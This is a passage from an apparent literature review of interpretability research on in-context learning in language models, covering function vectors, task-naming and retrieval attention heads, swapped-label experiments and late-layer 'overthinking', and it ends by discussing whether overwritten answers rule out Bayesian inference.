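Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the end of ordinary prompts, then ran prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J. The sum of those heads' average outputs is a function vector. They add this vector to the numbers already at a position, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite all of those numbers.

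Across six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translations, adding the vector to a query without demonstrations raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding it when the prompt had demonstrations with shuffled answers raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model gets right with ten ordinary demonstrations, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

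The antonym vector worked even when the prompt called for a synonym. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

The vectors worked best in the early and middle layers and did little in the late ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers later computations instead of performing the task itself. This fits a finding about recall in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). About two-thirds of the way through the network, a single update from the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each position separately, turned the model's representation of Poland into *Warsaw*. The same update promoted *Beijing* when it was added to a representation of China in a meaningless repeating prompt.

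If adding one fixed vector turns any country into its capital, the boundary between task and recall is less sharp than it seems. For antonyms, the later layers must do more than add a fixed vector to the word. If adding a vector turned *hot* into *cold* and *cold* into *hot*, adding it twice would change nothing, so the vector would have to be zero.

### Relation and format in the same vector

Function vectors encode the form of the answer as well as the relation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from different formats, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

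They then built prompts with three demonstrations of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. With antonyms as the first relation and *salty* as the query, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of *salé*, the French translation, and 2% to the antonym, *sweet*. The table shows how much probability the antonym vectors added to selected tokens.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
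|---|---|---|
| English questions | *sweet*, +56 points | *sweet*, +49 points |
| French questions | *su*, +31; *dou*, +27 | *sweet*, +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | *sweet*, +35 |

The concept vectors came from different heads than the function vectors, chosen because their outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. The top five heads of each type did not overlap in any of the four models. When the formats matched, concept vectors generally changed answers less than function vectors did. So models do have a fairly abstract representation of "opposite", but their answers to ordinary prompts with demonstrations depend mainly on a different one.

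A function vector from *hot → dloc* would probably mix the antonym relation with the backwards spelling in the same way. It might contain a strong signal for strings that look like reversed words and a weak one for opposites, which would make *gib* more likely. Comparing it with the concept vector for antonyms would test this.

The effects of individual demonstrations seem to combine roughly as a weighted sum. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked the prompt so that the last position could draw on only one demonstration at a time, and extracted a function vector for each. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma-2-2B (1 means the same direction). When two-thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one rule, the relevant heads attended more to the unambiguous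 ones. This is another reason to expect a few demonstrations like *hot → dloc* to be enough to identify the task.

### Heads that name the task and heads that answer

The most direct evidence for separate steps comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), in which Yang, Li and colleagues converted the outputs of individual attention heads into words. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, some heads produced *cities* when the task was to name a capital, and *opposite* when it was to find an antonym. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as *Tokyo*.

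Strengthening the heads that name the task made more retrieval heads produce the right answer and made those heads contribute more to that answer's score. It also corrected the model's answers to some prompts on which it had failed. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads can't be the only way the model represents a task.

The model sometimes failed because of a competing task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The model answered *America* instead of *Dodge*. North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and prompts of this kind activated the heads for "country" more strongly and those for "producer" less. The model can evidently recall a fact and still answer incorrectly because it inferred the wrong relation.

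The same measurements could locate the failure in letter reversal. If no head produces *opposite*, the model probably hasn't inferred the relation. If *opposite* appears but no retrieval head produces *small*, recall has failed. If *small* appears and the model still writes *gib*, the failure is in the spelling or in passing *small* on to that step. However, the heads for ordinary antonyms also produce the word *reverse*, so finding that word wouldn't prove that the model had detected the backwards spelling.

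Yang, Li and colleagues did find heads for both steps in some composite tasks, such as naming the capital of the country a park is in. Activating both sets of heads recovered 12–50% of performance. A model can therefore represent two relations for one answer, though this task doesn't require it to spell anything.

### An answer before its label

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes that a model first infers the answer and then maps it to the label words in the prompt. Classification offers another way to separate these steps, because the same answer can appear under different labels.

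To test this, they used pairs of prompts about whether one sentence follows from another. In the first prompt, the labels were *true* and *false*, and the model answered *true*. In the second, *cat* stood for *true* and *dog* for *false*, and the model answered *dog* for a different pair of sentences. They copied the numbers at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. If the copied numbers contain an answer that the model hasn't yet converted into a label, the model should answer the second prompt with *cat*, which was never a label in the first.

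In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, copying at an early layer usually left the answer as *dog*. At layers 18 to 20, the answer changed to *cat* at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of labels. At later layers, the answer increasingly became *true*, as if the model had already chosen the word. A similar middle stage appeared in larger models and in tasks on film reviews and news topics.

The copied numbers must have included at least part of an answer, not just a description of the sentences that the model then classified using the second prompt. Tao and colleagues tested this by changing the task in the first prompt, for example to telling government documents from fiction, while the second prompt still demonstrated the original task. The answers followed the first prompt's task more often than chance in all but one setting, although the results varied more than in the main experiment.

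The experiment didn't test swapped labels, so it doesn't show where a model carries out a swap. But it suggests why swapped labels are harder to learn than *foo* and *bar*. The later layers only have to connect an inferred answer to a new word when the label is *foo*, but with swapped labels they have to connect "good review" to *negative* when it already favors *positive*. To test whether the later layers carry out the swap, an experimenter could copy the middle-layer numbers for a good review from an ordinary prompt into a swapped-label prompt about a bad review. If they do, the answer should change from *positive* to *negative*.

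In letter reversal, the second stage would have to spell *small* backwards. Only about a third of Gemma-7B's layers remain after the point where answers can be transferred, which is consistent with the opposite appearing too late to be spelled backwards.

### Heads for recognition and learning under swapped labels

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had distinguished. They define recognition heads as those that push the model's output towards the labels as a group, for example *positive* and *negative*, and away from all other words. Learning heads push the output towards the correct label and away from the other labels. "Recognition" here is therefore closer to getting the form of the answer right than to inferring the whole task.

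In tests on Llama-3-8B, averaged over seven classification datasets, ablating the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%. The model still answered with labels but was worse at choosing the right one.

The learning heads were in earlier layers, at layer 17 of 32 on average, compared with layer 26 for the recognition heads. This counterintuitive order fits the account of Tao and colleagues, in which the model begins to distinguish the answers before it selects the words for them.

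When the labels were swapped, ablating the learning heads raised accuracy in all six models. The paper doesn't specify whether the original or the swapped label counted as correct. The learning heads were holding the model to its old associations if the swapped label was correct, or carrying out the swap if the original was. Yang, Cho and Inoue say they expected the rise because swapping invalidates the mapping these heads had captured, which fits the first reading better.

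The rise could also come from guessing. If a model scores 30% on a two-class task and then loses the ability to tell good reviews from bad, its score should rise to about 50%. The ablation is good evidence that these heads help to distinguish the classes, but it doesn't show which mapping they favor. Scores against both sets of labels, and the margin between the two labels, would help show which. Ablating the recognition heads brought accuracy close to zero, but this isn't evidence about override either, because the model mostly stopped answering with labels.

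Their test of a composite task is less relevant to letter reversal than its name suggests, because it combines two tasks whose answers don't depend on each other. A prompt pairs *France, big* with *Paris, small*, and the model has to complete *Germany, quick* with a capital and then an antonym.

Ablating the learning heads for one task had little effect on the other, while ablating the recognition heads for either task harmed both. The overlap figures imply that the tasks shared about half of their recognition heads and less than a third of their learning heads. If this extends to letter reversal, finding an opposite and spelling a word backwards probably use mostly different learning heads. An experimenter could identify the heads for ordinary antonyms and ablate them in a prompt such as *hot → dloc*. If the model still wrote *gib* as often as before, those heads probably contributed little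 to the error.

### False labels in the late layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, comparing prompts with correct labels to prompts with consistently swapped labels. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer and scored it against the original labels. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels until about layer 13 or 14 of 28. After that, it rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones.

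They call this "overthinking" because they treat the wrong labels as mistakes that the model should ignore. In an experiment on override, the same late change would count as success. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J was about twice as likely to choose the demonstrated wrong label after 40 demonstrations as at the start, so its errors weren't simply random.

Removing all of GPT-J's layers after the 16th raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, and lowered it only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, when the labels were correct. Ablating just the attention heads in those layers had almost the same effect, while ablating just the feed-forward parts had very little.

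The late layers explain only part of the effect. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations was 28 percentage points in the full model and 16 points without the late layers, so more than half of the effect was already present by layer 16. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, removing the late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels by less than 1 point.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads that attend to earlier inputs of the same class and copy their labels. In a toy task that labels vegetables *sport*, such a head attends to the earlier *sport* labels when the query is *beet*. Ablating five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by 38.9% on average, and hardly lowered accuracy when the labels were correct.

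Some apparent override is therefore lookup guided by meaning. Such attention heads can help with swapped labels, but they can't produce *llams* because it isn't in the prompt.

A memorized answer can also compete with one copied from the prompt. For the prompts that name London as the capital of Poland, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* identifies an attention head in layer 15 that favors the memorized capital and one in layer 19 that favors the capital in the prompt. Multiplying the layer 15 head's output by −0.7 switched the answer from the memorized capital to the one in the prompt in 86% of cases.

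A negative multiplier makes the head push against the memorized capital, whereas a multiplier of zero would only switch the head off. The result shows that a single head can control the outcome, but not that it normally does. Turning down recall would also be the wrong fix when the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, a model that must write *nilreB* (*Berlin* backwards) for Germany still has to recall *Berlin*.

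### A correct answer that disappears

*In-Context Fixation* reports an even sharper change between layers. Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B eight demonstrations that were all labeled *cat*, followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy measured with the logit lens was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 of 16 and had fallen to 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overwrites it.

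The evidence for the first half of this claim is weak. Accuracy is the share of dog descriptions for which *dog* is more probable than *cat*. If the middle layers made *dog* more probable for every description, including those of cats, accuracy would also be 100%. Comparing the prompt with one that has balanced labels doesn't rule this out, because the same bias would appear in both. Accuracy with balanced labels also fell, from about 100% to 49%. Scoring the middle layers on descriptions of cats would show whether they have this bias.

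Patching provides stronger evidence. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs at three layers with those from a matching prompt with balanced labels. The probability of *dog* rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% with balanced labels. Replacing the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads produced 88% of the recovery. But ablating heads that promote the repeated label didn't restore *dog*, which suggests that other heads can promote that label too. Patching therefore locates much of the difference between the two prompts in these attention outputs, but it doesn't prove that the model had a correct answer and then lost it.

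### Does overwriting rule out Bayesian inference?

Liu argues that no Bayesian learner would compute the correct answer and then discard it. But a Bayesian account describes the probabilities a model ends up with, not the order in which the network calculates them.

Suppose that after eight *cat* labels, the rule "always answer *cat*" has 98% of the weight and "name the animal" has 2%. For a description of a dog,

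P(*dog*) = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 2%

To calculate this, a network has to work out that the second rule gives *dog*, so the word could well be readable in the middle layers before the later layers reduce its probability. Its disappearance is therefore compatible with Bayesian inference, even if Liu is right about the middle layers. Liu also accepts that, on the Bayesian account, identical labels are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer.

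Another of Liu's results fits that account. Qwen3-8B classified 42% of the dog descriptions correctly when seven of the eight labels were *cat*, and none when all eight were. A single *dog* label contradicts the rule "always answer *cat*", so it should make a large difference.

One corrected label helped only when it came at the end of the prompt. This order effect is harder to explain unless the learner allows for the rule to change partway through.

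Yang, Li and colleagues suggest how a network might accumulate this kind of evidence. As the number of demonstrations grew, more heads produced outputs that named the task, and these outputs became stronger. At least one of these two measures rose with accuracy in 14 of 17 tasks. This is only a correlation, and the signals could grow without following the rule for posterior odds. A proper test would estimate the weight of each rule from some prompts, use it to predict the final probabilities for others, and check whether changing these heads shifts those probabilities by the predicted amount.
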